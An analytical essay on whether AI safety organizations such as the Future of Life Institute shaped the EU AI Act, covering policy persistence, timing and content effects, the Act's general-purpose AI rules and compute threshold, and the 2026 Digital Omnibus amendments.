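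None of these studies covers AI law, and there are reasons to expect an AI clause to be less persistent than the referendum policies were. Freitas-Groff thinks policies persist mainly because people stop paying attention after the vote. He found somewhat less persistence where interest was likely to grow afterwards, as it has with AI. He also found that in Congress, where legislators can adjust a proposal's strength, failed policies often passed later in a weaker form. The strength of the AI Act's duties is also adjustable. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, and the Commission can change this threshold without going through the full procedure for a new law.

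Patashnik also warns that policies are fragile when they impose large losses on a few and spread small benefits across many. That describes the duties for models with systemic risk fairly well, because a handful of wealthy companies bear the costs. A clause may also become useless without being repealed. Freitas-Groff counts a policy as persistent if it remains law, but a testing duty written for today's models might do nothing for the AI systems of 2040.

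But EU law is hard to undo, because removing a clause takes a new law, and the clause stays if the institutions fail to agree on one. Patashnik notes that laws with support from only one party are more likely to be repealed, and the AI Act had broad support across parties. He also argues that policies last longer when they lead firms to make investments that are hard to reverse. A company that has built its testing around a duty has less to gain from its repeal, and may even come to defend it. Patashnik and Zelizer are more cautious about relying on this in *The Struggle to Remake Politics*, where they argue that political scientists have paid too little attention to how fragile inherited policies are.

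Ten to twenty years seems a reasonable range for how long a clause on AI would last, though this is a judgment. The break-even point of 13 years falls inside that range, so these numbers can't settle whether the content effect or the timing effect is larger. If a group had raised a clause's chance of adoption by 30 points, the break-even point would be only about seven years, and the evidence would favor the content effect.

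### How an earlier proposal can change the final text

When a proposal arrives can affect the law's final content, although the model treats timing and content as separate. One reason is path dependence, meaning that early choices make later alternatives harder to adopt. A first draft defines categories, and the rest of the text refers to them. A negotiator who wants a different category two years later has to rewrite every article that depends on the old one and then persuade colleagues to reopen settled matters. Adding a paragraph within the existing structure is much easier.

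Such categories can outlive the law that introduced them. The EU's 1995 data protection directive distinguished controllers, who decide why and how to use personal data, from processors, who handle the data for them. The General Data Protection Regulation kept both categories when it replaced the directive in 2018, even though cloud computing and social media had made them harder to tell apart. Anyone who influenced that distinction in the early 1990s had a content effect that lasted decades. A group that gets a new category into an early draft, as some hoped to do with general-purpose AI, might have a similar effect even if later negotiators rewrite all the duties attached to it.

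The other reason is that opportunities to legislate are brief. The political scientist John Kingdon described policymaking as three mostly independent streams: problems people notice, solutions experts have worked out, and political circumstances such as elections and public mood. Major change becomes possible when all three meet, which he called a policy window. Advocates can't usually open a window, but they can have a proposal ready when one opens. Gill and colleagues note that bills rarely pass in their first year and that legislators regularly reintroduce them until a window opens.

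A proposal on powerful models that was ready in early 2023, soon after ChatGPT came out, could enter the Parliament's position that June. The same proposal in January 2024, a month after the political deal, would have had to wait for an amendment, and attention might have moved elsewhere by then. A year's delay could therefore have kept the clause out of the law entirely. In the earlier example, if a finished text had a 55% chance of entering the law and a hurried one had 40%, the whole 15-point effect on content would come from having written the text early.

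How much a ready text mattered depends on how quickly others could have written something similar. Officials, companies and digital-rights groups could all draft amendments once the subject became urgent. If drafting took them a few weeks and the law stayed open to changes for a year, a ready text added little. If the proposal needed technical work that few people could do, such as defining which models are dangerous enough for extra duties, it could have added a lot. Freitas-Groff's results fit this. He estimates that a successful campaign raises the chance that the policy is in force later by around 60 percentage points, compared with around 40 for passing one that is already on the ballot. The effect is smaller for a measure already on the ballot because its proponents will often try again if they lose.

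Windows also make timing effects larger than they look. Suppose that without a group's work, a rule would have had a 90% chance of coming two years later and a 10% chance of never coming because the window had closed. If the rule lasts 20 years and each year is worth one unit, the group's work is worth 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.8 units, almost twice the value of the two years alone. More than half of that value comes from avoiding the 10% risk of losing the rule, which an evaluator would miss by recording only that the rule came two years earlier.

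### When earlier is worse

The examples so far assume that a rule is equally good whenever legislators write it. With a new technology, an early rule may be worse because nobody yet understands what needs regulating. David Collingridge described this dilemma in 1980, arguing that a technology is easy to control while it is young but that its effects are hard to foresee until it has become hard to control.

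Suppose legislators can pass a flawed rule now, worth 0.8 units a year, or wait two years and pass a better one worth 1 unit a year. Over the next 20 years, the flawed rule gives 16 units and the better one gives 18, so moving early loses 2 units. If legislators correct the flawed rule after five years, moving early gives 4 + 15 = 19 units and is the better choice. The two choices are equal if the correction takes ten years.

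Persistence therefore makes a bad clause more harmful, just as it makes a good one more valuable. Groups that press for early rules on AI have reason to ask for review dates and for technical details that regulators can update, even though these provisions also make the rules easier to weaken later. A compute threshold is worth making updatable because developers may learn to train equally capable models with far less computation. A definition that many other articles refer to is much harder to correct.

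An earlier law could also have left out content that the safety organizations wanted. If the EU had passed the AI Act by the autumn of 2022, about 18 months after the Commission proposed it, the law would have predated ChatGPT and might well have lacked the extra duties for the most capable models. A group that had helped to speed up the Act would have brought it forward by nearly two years, but might have lost the clauses it cared about most.

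## Would the EU have regulated AI anyway?

The EU would very probably have passed a general AI law without the safety organizations. Ursula von der Leyen promised one in July 2019, while a candidate for Commission president, and FLI's first recorded request about such a law came eleven months later. But her promise left open how the law would treat the most powerful models, and some of the EU's other AI plans have since collapsed.

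### What the EU had promised by April 2021

Some EU law applied to AI before anyone proposed an AI Act. Manufacturers of machinery, toys and medical devices had to ensure that their products met safety requirements before selling them, whether or not the products contained AI. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, gave people a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions, with some exceptions, and a right to meaningful information about the logic behind them.

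At first, the European Commission did not plan a law on AI. Its first AI strategy, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* (2018), committed it to ethics guidelines by the end of that year, and to guidance on product liability and a report on gaps in the safety and liability rules by mid-2019. It would review existing laws only "if necessary". The day the strategy came out, the consumer organization BEUC regretted, in *European Commission artificial intelligence plans postpone hard decisions to later* (2018), that the Commission had not clearly committed even to updating the safety and liability rules.

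The European Commission appointed a High-Level Expert Group of 52 people from companies, universities and civil society to write the guidelines. In April 2019, the group published seven requirements for trustworthy AI, including human oversight, technical robustness and transparency. They were voluntary, but more than 350 organizations tested them and sent feedback. The Commission concluded from the feedback that existing law in many sectors did not specifically cover transparency, traceability and human oversight, which gave it an argument for legislating.

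Von der Leyen (2019) made the first firm promise of a law in *A Union that strives for more*, her program as a candidate. She said she would propose legislation on the "human and ethical implications" of AI within her first 100 days in office, and she named the GDPR as an example of the European approach that other countries had followed. She wrote the program after talks with the Parliament's political groups, whose votes she needed. EDRi, a network of European digital-rights groups, thought that including issues important to the Greens and Socialists had probably changed some members' minds. The promise therefore seems more likely to have come from party politics than from lobbying by safety organizations.

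She missed the deadline. On day 80 the Commission published a White Paper, which is a consultation document, instead of a law (Kayser-Bril, *EU Commission publishes white paper on AI regulation 20 days before schedule*). The paper, published in February 2020, outlined duties for high-risk uses of AI and warned that national rules would fragment the EU's market if the Commission did nothing. The Commission had not yet committed to a particular text, but by June 2020 it had promised to publish a legal framework in early 2021, according to the Open Society Foundations' *Response to European Commission Consultation on the White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020).

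In December 2020 the Commission also proposed the Digital Services Act, which covers illegal content and other harms on online platforms, and the Digital Markets Act, which limits the market power of the largest platforms. Both became law in 2022, which shows that the EU was willing to regulate large American companies, though neither committed it to a general law on AI. The Digital Services Act also makes the largest platforms assess the "systemic risks" of their services, including those from their recommendation algorithms. The EU later used the same term for AI models.

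The proposal of 21 April 2021 committed the Commission to a complete draft, more than a year later than von der Leyen had promised.

### Where the safety organizations were

People concerned about severe risks from AI were involved from the start. In its 2018 strategy, the Commission said its ethics guidelines would draw on similar efforts, and a footnote listed FLI's Asilomar principles as one of three international examples. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded both FLI and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), was a member of the expert group that wrote the guidelines. The final version contained a short passage on long-term concerns. The group mentioned artificial general intelligence (AGI) only in a footnote to that passage, where it added that many people considered such concerns unrealistic. None of the guidelines' seven requirements dealt with AGI.

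The White Paper consultation gave these groups a formal opportunity to comment. The Future of Life Institute's *Foresight in AI Regulation Open Letter* (2020) appeared on 14 June, the day the consultation closed, with over 120 signatories. That month, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then at Oxford, submitted *Consultation on the European Commission’s White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), and researchers at Cambridge and elsewhere, including Maas, Hagerty and Whittlestone, submitted *Response to the European Commission’s consultation on AI*. In later feedback on the proposal, which CSER published, some of the Cambridge researchers described "many useful discussions with the Commission". Such discussions could have influenced officials without appearing in the consultation record.

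These were a few of the more than 1,200 responses. According to the Commission's summary, 42% of respondents wanted a new regulatory framework for AI and only 3% thought that current law was fully sufficient. The Future of Life Institute also knew that a law was coming, since its *FLI June 2020 Newsletter* (2020) reported that the Commission hoped to pass AI legislation early the next year.

FLI's detailed requests are in the Future of Life Institute's *Additional Comments on the “White Paper* (2020), which lists ten recommendations. Here is how some of them compare with the proposal of April 2021:

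| What FLI asked for | In the proposal? | Other likely source |
|---|---|---|
| More than two levels of risk | Yes, four levels | Germany's Data Ethics Commission |
| Monitoring of self-learning systems after sale | Yes, for all high-risk systems | Product-safety law |
| Periodic reassessment of self-learning systems | Partly: after a substantial change, or when a certificate expires | The White Paper |
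| Assessment of harms to society | Mostly no | – |
| Disclosure of conflicts of interest | No | – |
| Assessment of an AI system's "loyalty" | No | – |

The proposal included the requests that FLI shared with others, but not its most distinctive ones. If FLI had shaped the draft, at least one of its unusual ideas would probably appear there. The Commission already had the idea of reassessment when FLI supported it, and FLI quoted the Commission's statement in the White Paper that systems which learn from experience may need repeated assessments. The Cambridge researchers were still asking for a broader evaluation of societal harms after the proposal came out.

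FLI may instead have helped prevent the rules from being weakened. In a letter, it warned the Commission that many companwould ask for a weaker approach. The think tank ITIF took the letter seriously enough to publish a rebuttal, *EU Policymakers Should Ignore AI Concern Trolls* (2020). But consumer organizations and digital-rights groups also opposed weaker rules, and there is no known sign that the letter kept the Commission from dropping its plans.

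### Where the main parts of the proposal came from

The proposal sorted AI by risk. It banned a few practices, imposed strict duties on high-risk systems, required some others to be transparent and left the rest mostly alone. The idea of several levels most likely came from Germany, whose Data Ethics Commission had recommended five, from no regulation for harmless systems to a complete ban for the most dangerous. The European Commission cited this recommendation in the White Paper, four months before FLI asked for more levels. The American government also disliked a simple split between high-risk and other AI. Its chief technology officer, Michael Kratsios, said the day after the White Paper came out that the United States preferred a "spectrum of sorts", according to Mondaq.

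The procedure for the high-risk duties comes from product-safety law. Before selling a system, a provider must assess whether it conforms to the rules, sometimes with an outside body, and then mark it as compliant. The duties themselves, such as human oversight and robustness, are close to the expert group's requirements.

The list of high-risk uses has a different history. Inside Privacy's *European Commission’s White Paper on Artificial Intelligence (Part 2 of 4)* explains that the White Paper generally counted a use as high-risk only if both the sector and the use were risky. But AI used in employment or for remote biometric identification would always count as high-risk, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Proposes Risk-Based Framework for Potential AI Regulations* (2020). The proposal kept both and listed eight areas, including education, policing, border control and critical infrastructure.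 Most of them reflect concerns about discrimination and fundamental rights that the Commission had set out in the White Paper. None of the eight deals with losing control of an advanced AI system or with using one to make weapons.

The expert group and the digital-rights groups probably did the most to bring about the prohibitions. The proposal banned social scoring by public authorities, two kinds of harmful manipulation, and, with exceptions, live biometric identification by police in public places. The expert group had already recommended a ban on the mass scoring of individuals in June 2019. A leaked draft of the White Paper considered a temporary ban on facial recognition in public places, but according to CMS's *High-risk AI*, the published version left out the surveillance material. In January 2021 a coalition of digital-rights groups asked the Commission for "red lines" in EDRi's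 *Civil society call for the introduction of red lines* (2021). The proposal included a partial ban on live biometric identification three months later. FLI is a less likely cause than these groups, because it did not ask for a ban on any use of AI in any of its ten recommendations.

### How certain was an AI law?

Forecasts from before 2021 are especially useful because they are free of hindsight. *Von der Leyen, new Commission take aim at AI legislation* (Atlantic Council, 2019) predicted that the EU would probably become the leading regulator of AI, as it had for privacy. But *Von der Leyen Commission's major projects* (Agence Europe) reported rumors that the initiative would be "relatively hollow". *Vestager promises EU ethical rules for AI* (Digital Watch) reported that Margrethe Vestager, the incoming commissioner for digital policy, repeated the 100-day promise but said she would be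 careful not to over-regulate.

Von der Leyen's other promises give some idea of how reliable this one was. She set the same 100-day deadline for a European Green Deal, a legal instrument on minimum wages and binding measures on pay transparency. The Commission presented the Green Deal on time. It proposed the minimum wage and pay transparency laws months late, but both passed. She also wrote that the EU should act alone if there was no global agreement on a digital tax by the end of 2020, but the Commission put its plan for such a tax on hold in July 2021.

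The EU could also have chosen a weaker law. In October 2020, Denmark and 13 other member states asked the Commission to rely on soft law such as self-regulation and voluntary labels. While drafting its proposal, the Commission considered a voluntary labeling scheme and separate rules for each sector. Either would have responded to von der Leyen's promise without resembling the AI Act.

The following estimates of the chance that the EU would adopt a binding, general AI law by the end of 2024 are judgments, not calculations:

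| Date | What the EU had committed to | Estimated chance |
|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | Ethics guidelines and a review of liability rules | 25% |
| July 2019 | The candidate's promise to propose a law | 65% |
| February 2020 | An outline of possible duties | 75% |
| June 2020 | A date for the legal framework | 80% |
| April 2021 | A complete draft | 85% |

The last figure is slightly below the base rate of about 90% for EU proposals because a law could pass but miss the 2024 deadline. If the June 2020 figure is about right, FLI's letter and comments could have raised the chance by at most 20 percentage points, and probably by far less, given how many others wanted a law. If the June 2020 figure were 60%, the effect could have been larger, but we would still need evidence that the safety organizations produced it.

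The largest increase came in July 2019. Safety organizations would have had to act before then to contribute much to an AI law, and there seems to be no sign that they asked von der Leyen for one.

### What a forecaster would have expected on general-purpose models

A well-informed observer in July 2021 would have known about general-purpose models, since OpenAI had announced GPT-3, a language model that could do many different tasks, the year before. But the observer would have had little reason to expect separate rules for them. The proposal tied duties to use, as product-safety law does, so a model with no particular purpose did not fit it. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) describes the original proposal as mainly an effort to harmonize the rules for AI across the EU's market. It adds that ChatGPT's popularity surprised EU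 legislators in 2023.

Even FLI did not include the subject in its ten recommendations of 2020, which dealt at length with systems that keep learning after sale. An observer might have expected an amendment about who is responsible when one company builds another's model into a high-risk product, but would have given special testing duties for the most capable models perhaps a 10% chance.

That 10% is too low for the baseline because it doesn't account for ChatGPT. The main question about FLI's influence on the GPAI rules is how much ChatGPT alone would have raised the figure.

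### When momentum reverses

In 2018, an observer would probably have expected the EU's next AI rules to be about liability. According to a European Commission staff paper, the Commission had said in May 2017 that it would consider adapting the law to new digital technologies. The 2018 strategy set dates for work on liability but promised no AI law. That work led to the proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to claim compensation. The Commission gave up the proposal in early 2025, after more than seven years of official work on the subject. A separate revision of the product liability rules, which now cover software, did pass.

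The Commission said it withdrew the directive because it saw no prospect of agreement. Csernatoni (2025), in *The EU's AI Power Play*, describes the withdrawal as part of a broader turn toward deregulation. In his 2024 report on the European economy, Mario Draghi had blamed inconsistent and restrictive regulation for much of the EU's weak competitiveness, and US Vice President JD Vance urged Europe to ease its technology rules in February 2025. The two explanations are compatible, since governments worried about competitiveness were less likely to agree on new liability rules.

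The AI Act was next. On 7 November 2025, a spokesman said the Commission was "fully behind" the Act but was considering adjustments after complaints from industry and member states, according to AFP's *EU eyes tweaks to AI law to heed tech industry 'concerns'* (2025). Twelve days later, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that would delay the high-risk duties by up to 16 months. There was also a practical reason for a delay, since the technical standards and guidelines that companies needed in order to comply were not ready.

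Fudan University's *The EU AI Act's First Revision* (2026) describes how the Council and Parliament responded to the Commission's proposal. The Commission wanted the duties to start once the standards were ready, but both insisted on fixed dates. They also resisted some of the cuts. For example, the Council restored a requirement that providers register systems they have decided are not high-risk. The Council and Parliament also added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. The Parliament adopted its position on 26 March 2026 by 569 votes to 45.

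Despite that majority, the talks that spring failed. The main dispute was over machinery and medical devices, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*. Parliament's center-right, backed by Germany, wanted these products to follow their own sectoral laws instead of the AI Act, but several member states and the center-left objected. The German government was itself divided, as the Social Democrats in the German parliament had written to their European colleagues the day before to oppose any weakening. Without a deal, the original Act would have stayed in force and most high-risk duties would have started on 2 August 2026, so everyone who wanted a delay had a reason to compromise.

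The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the 2 August deadline, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties for uses such as employment and policing now start on 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. The new bans on sexual images and on AI-generated child sexual abuse material apply from 2 December 2026.

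Extending the EU's upward trend from 2018 to 2024 would have led to the wrong prediction that a liability directive would pass and high-risk duties would apply in August 2026. The delay to the high-risk duties can also cancel the effect of earlier adoption. If a group had helped the EU adopt the Act two months sooner, those duties would have been due two months sooner, but the Omnibus would probably have moved them to the same fixed dates, so they would have started no earlier. The delay would not have cancelled a gain on the GPAI duties, which had already applied since August 2025.

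A turn toward deregulation makes it more important that the GPAI duties got into the Act in 2024. As an invented example, suppose the Act had passed without them and the next chance to add them was an amendment in 2027. Suppose also that the duties would last 20 years if passed in 2024, and that the amendment would only start them three years late. If support for regulation had kept rising, the amendment would be very likely, say 90%, and missing the 2024 Act would have lost 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 20 = 4.7 years of the duties on average. If the turn toward deregulation cut that chance to 30%, the average loss would be 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 20 = 14.9 years, about three times as much. Most of that larger loss would come from the chance that the duties were never added (a content effect) rather than from their starting late (a timing effect).

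But momentum can also return. Around the time the Omnibus talks failed, a committee of the European Parliament invited the AI company Anthropic to a hearing about its Mythos model, which it had decided not to release for fear the model could exploit software vulnerabilities. If concern about such models raised the chance of an amendment to 60%, missing the 2024 Act would have delayed regulation by 9.8 years.

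## Did safety organizations bring general-purpose AI into the AI Act?

The AI Act would probably have covered general-purpose AI even without the safety organizations, because ChatGPT made the subject hard to leave out. It is more plausible that the organizations had some influence on the Act's strictest duties, which deal partly with severe risks, such as AI that helps people make weapons. Five months before the final deal, FLI asked the EU to address such risks. But FLI lost on other points, including whether the Act should treat all general-purpose AI models alike.

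### The first text was an exemption

The Commission's proposal tied duties to a system's intended purpose, so developers of general-purpose systems mostly escaped them. FLI's August 2021 paper used GPT-3 as an example of the problem, since it often wrote sentences linking Muslims to bombs and murder. FLI wanted providers to assess all of a system's intended uses and its foreseeable misuses, according to a reader's notes on the paper, *FutureOfLifeInstitute2021PositionPaperAIAct*.

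Six days after FLI's paper, Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues described the gap more precisely in *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission's Proposal for a Regulation* (2021). They were academics, mostly at Cambridge, and some belonged to CSER, which counts as a safety organization. They pointed out that if one company adapted another's language model for legal or medical decisions, the proposal did not make clear which company had to meet the requirements. They urged the Commission to deal with high-risk uses of such systems before the systems became more dominant in the market. Uuk took part in FLI's campaign, but the Cambridge submission supports his account that FLI was not alone in warning of the gap.

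Slovenia, which held the Council presidency in the second half of 2021, wrote the first text on the subject. On 5 October it asked the member states for written comments on the first 29 articles, and 18 of them replied. The Council of the EU's *Progress report* (2021) says the Slovenes based their draft on these comments and on discussions in the Council, and it names no outside group as a source. It also notes that the maker of a general-purpose system may have little influence over whether another company's product complies, a problem close to the one in the Cambridge submission.

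The Slovenian presidency's solution to this problem was the opposite of what FLI wanted. Under its proposed Article 52a, selling a general-purpose system would not by itself bring the system under the Act. A company that used the system for a regulated purpose, or built it into a product with such a purpose, would become the provider and take on all the duties. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) quotes the accompanying recital (an explanatory paragraph), which said that such systems had no intended purpose in the Act's sense.

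Uuk correctly describes the Slovenian text as the earliest hint that GPAI might need its own treatment, but he leaves out that the treatment was an exemption. If FLI had persuaded the Slovenes, the text would probably have placed at least one duty on the original developer. FLI's warning may still have drawn their attention to the gap, but the member states' comments could have done that too. The exemption suited the large developers, who wanted the companies using their models to bear the duties. It also followed from the Commission's focus on how AI is used, so officials could have written it without any lobbying.

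### How the Council changed its mind in 2022

France took over the presidency in January 2022 and reversed the Slovenian approach within five months. The Council of the EU's *Text de compromis de la présidence* (2022), dated 13 May, deleted Article 52a and replaced it with Articles 4a to 4c, which gave duties to the original developer. In March, the Future of Life Institute had published its own draft of Articles 4a to 4c:

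| | FLI's draft, March 2022 | French text, May 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | All general-purpose systems | Those that may serve as high-risk systems or parts of them |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Required | Required |
| Risk management, data quality and documentation | "To the fullest extent possible" | Required |
| Who checks compliance | An outside body | The provider |
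| Opt-out | None | Providers can exclude high-risk uses in the instructions, if they do so in good faith |
| Small and medium-sized firms | No exemption | Exempt |

The matching article numbers are weaker evidence than they seem that the French copied FLI. The Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022), from the same month as the French text, reports that the French were considering moving the Slovenian article to 4a and that parliamentary committees had suggested amendments to "Article 4a/52a". The number was therefore already in circulation, and FLI may have taken it from someone else.

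The definitions are also similar, as both list image and speech recognition, audio and video generation, pattern detection, question answering and translation. But this list comes from the Slovenian recital of November 2021, so here FLI copied the officials.

FLI credited others for parts of its proposal. Axel Voss, a German center-right member of the Parliament, had already suggested a version of FLI's recommendation on general-purpose systems in a draft opinion for the legal affairs committee. FLI took another argument from ALLAI, a Dutch responsible-AI organization. ALLAI had warned that if the original developers had no duties, the whole burden would fall on the companies using their systems, and that small firms might find compliance technically impossible. The French gave a similar reason for their text, which they said would share responsibility fairly along the value chain, the companies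 that help produce an AI product. Several member states had already asked the Slovenes to reconsider how the Act divided responsibility along that chain.

The French text leaves out FLI's most demanding requests, which were duties for every general-purpose system and checks by an outside body. The Commission's 2021 proposal had also left out FLI's most demanding requests. The evidence is therefore consistent with France having heard similar complaints from several sources, including FLI.

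A Politico report from November 2022 gives FLI more credit. According to a summary by the Armenian outlet NEWS.am, Politico reported that FLI had influenced some of the most controversial parts of the Act and that Google and Microsoft had lost arguments to it. FLI's Brussels team had only three people. Kai Zenner, who advised Voss on the Act, told Politico that FLI was pragmatic, had legal and technical expertise and raised many good points, though it sometimes worried too much about the technology. Zenner's account is useful because he worked for a legislator and spoke before ChatGPT's release could color his view. But his remarks describe FLI's reputation and don't show that any particular article would have been different without it.

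FLI also did not lobby alone. In June 2022, *The EU AI law will not be future-proof* (Shrishak and Uuk, 2022) argued for regulating general-purpose systems. Uuk worked for FLI, but Kris Shrishak worked for the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, whose main concern is rights, not severe risks from advanced AI. If an official changed a draft after reading their article, no one could sensibly divide the credit between the two organizations.

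The Czech presidency, which followed the French, kept the duties but postponed the details. In September 2022 it revised Article 4b to adapt the requirements to general-purpose systems, according to the Council of the EU (2022). The Council's final position left the Commission to adapt the duties later through implementing acts, detailed rules that don't require a new law. Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* notes that earlier Czech drafts already contained this provision.

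The member states adopted that position unanimously on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so ChatGPT can't be the reason the Council wanted to cover general-purpose AI. Other systems may have influenced the Council. The Mozilla Foundation's *How the EU can take on general purpose AI* described a heated debate in which the examples were GPT-3 and image generators such as DALL·E and Stable Diffusion. Officials who followed the news in 2022 would have had reason to think about such systems even if nobody had lobbied them.

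Companies opposed broad rules for general-purpose AI. BusinessEurope, the main European employers' federation, complained that such regulation "defies the logic of the risk-based approach". Shortly before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI argued to the EU that rules should focus on the risks of applications and not on the technology, according to *Byte by byte* by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. The group thinks large technology companies applied pressure before the Council decided to leave the hard questions to the Commission. The companies may have caused the delay, but the Council still rejected their main request by keeping duties for the original developers.

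### The Parliament's position and the company campaign

Members of the Parliament were debating general-purpose AI by the summer of 2022, but ChatGPT made the debate much more intense. By March 2023 Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, the co-rapporteurs who led the Parliament's work on the Act, had proposed that systems be treated as high-risk if they write complex texts without human oversight. Voss objected that this would cover many activities that were not risky at all.

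In April, a dozen members working on the Act, including both co-rapporteurs, wrote a letter responding to FLI's open letter on pausing AI training. They distanced themselves from FLI's more alarming statements but shared some of its concerns, and they promised rules designed for foundation models. Their letter is good evidence that they noticed FLI but weaker evidence that FLI changed the Act, because the co-rapporteurs were already working on rules for such systems.

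Corporate Europe Observatory counted 277 meetings on AI that members registered in 2023, up to October. Industry and trade associations accounted for 185 of them and civil society for about one in ten. The busiest month was March, with 67 meetings, including four each with Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. These counts measure access rather than influence, since a member can meet a company often and still vote against its position. But the Parliament did drop the idea of making all general-purpose systems high-risk.

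In June 2023, the Parliament chose a more targeted approach and added Article 28b, which covered foundation models. It defined these much as researchers at Stanford had, as models trained on broad data that others can adapt to many tasks. Providers would have to show how they dealt with foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. Bruegel's *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence* explains that providers would have to identify these risks with the help of independent experts and test their models. Providers of models that generate text or images would also have to disclose that content came from AI and summarize their use of copyrighted training data.

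Sarah Chander of EDRi complained that this was much narrower than the Parliament's earlier work on general-purpose systems. Academics and rights groups had also been asking for wider coverage. The AI Now Institute's brief called for rules covering the whole life cycle of general-purpose AI, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk*. AlgorithmWatch developed its recommendations at a workshop of academics and civil society organizations in Amsterdam that July.

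FLI liked the Parliament's duties for foundation models but wanted them to apply to all general-purpose AI (GPAI) systems, so it supported the Council's approach of treating all GPAI alike (Brakel and Uuk 2023, *FLI Position Paper*). It feared that developers would avoid the extra rules by not letting European companies build on their models. For example, it thought Anthropic's Claude might not count as a foundation model because Anthropic offered it only as a finished product.

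### The deal of December 2023

The negotiators met four times between June and October 2023 without settling the rules for general-purpose AI. According to the Council of the EU's *Analysis of the final compromise text with a view to agreement* (2024), these meetings only explored possible compromises on the subject.

The opposition that France, Germany and Italy declared in November had been building for months. The French government thought the duties proposed by the Parliament were too strict, and it hoped that Mistral AI, a start-up launched in May 2023, would become a European rival to OpenAI. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral, wrote that the rules would effectively ban European language models. He helped start an open letter in which 150 European companies warned of disproportionate compliance costs. The American companies made more specific requests. Microsoft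 wanted to remove the references to independent experts, and Meta sent member states a 134-page document with suggested wording for dozens of articles.

The member states' ambassadors gave Spain, which then held the presidency, a revised mandate on 29 November and 1 December. A deal followed on 8 December, after what Gstrein and colleagues call a 36-hour negotiating marathon. It replaced both earlier approaches with basic duties for all GPAI models and further duties for those with systemic risk. Here is how the result compares with FLI's requests of July 2023:

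| What FLI asked for | In the final Act? |
|---|---|
| The same rules for all GPAI | No, two tiers |
| No opt-out for providers that exclude high-risk uses | Yes |
| Checks by an outside body before release | No, providers may test their own models |
| Checks on what customers do with the models | No |
| An independent EU agency for AI | Partly: an AI Office inside the Commission |
| Attention to risks to society as a whole | Yes, for models with systemic risk |

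Under the Act, a model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Capabilities are hard to measure, which is the reason for the presumption based on 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) of training. A provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add models below the threshold. A common approximation for language models is:

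training computation ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. GPT-3, the model that FLI and the Cambridge researchers warned about in 2021, had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens. That gives roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thirtieth of the threshold. A model with 100 billion parameters would cross the threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

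It isn't clear who proposed the number. Clarke and colleagues had suggested in 2021 that the EU's public database of AI systems might one day record the computation used in training, but did not propose a threshold. FLI's May 2022 paper included a graph of the computation behind well-known models, but its July 2023 requests did not mention a threshold. A more immediate precedent was President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023, which required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

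The EU's figure is ten times lower. The Commission said after the deal that this threshold covered GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. A threshold of 10^26 would probably have covered no model that existed at the time, while one much lower than the EU's might soon have covered Mistral's. The EU's figure therefore suited a compromise in which the leading American companies would face the extra duties and European start-ups would not, at least for a while. This is an inference from which companies were above and below the threshold, and there seems to be no public record of why the negotiators chose it.

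### Would the Act have covered general-purpose AI anyway?

The case that outside groups influenced the Act's coverage of general-purpose AI is moderately strong for the Council's 2022 draft but weak for the final law. Between November 2021 and May 2022, before ChatGPT existed, the Council went from exempting developers to giving them duties, and FLI and ALLAI were arguing for that change at the time. The final law came after ChatGPT, which reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within about two months. Even without the safety organizations, the Parliament would have seen that growth and heard rights groups and academics calling for rules.

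Early coverage may have helped in November 2023. France, Germany and Italy had voted for the Council's position the year before, so they had already accepted that developers should have some duties. If the Council's position had still been the Slovenian exemption, the three countries could have defended it as the member states' agreed view. The Parliament would then have had to win agreement in the final weeks that developers should have any duties at all.

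In my judgment, the chance of binding duties for GPAI providers was about 90% without the safety organizations and 95% with them. Without the digital-rights groups, ALLAI and the academics as well, it might have been 80%. Any effect was on what the Act said. There is little sign of an effect on when it passed, because drafting the GPAI rules earlier would not have made the rest of the Act pass sooner.

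The member states' written comments on Article 52a, which the French presidency reviewed in early 2022, would be the most useful evidence. If several governments asked for duties on developers before FLI published its draft in March, the change probably did not depend on FLI. If none did, and a French official remembered working from FLI's text, the case that FLI caused it would be much stronger. Zenner could also say whether Voss got his version of the idea from FLI's paper of August 2021.

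### Who wanted two tiers?

The two tiers look more like a response to companies and member states than a success for FLI. FLI had argued against separate classes five months earlier, so the claim that it brought about this part of the Act fails the hoop test. Microsoft, by contrast, welcomed the Parliament's targeted approach. Google wanted the Act to cover only the most capable foundation models, and only when companies used them for high-risk purposes.

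There are two complications. First, FLI had objected to a division based on how developers sold their models, and it might have objected less to one based on capabilities. It might also have preferred strict duties for a few models to none at all, an outcome that seemed possible in November 2023. Second, FLI was not the only organization concerned about advanced AI. In September 2023, The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, proposed tiered rules with the strictest duties for the most advanced models. Its proposal resembles the final Act more than FLI's does.

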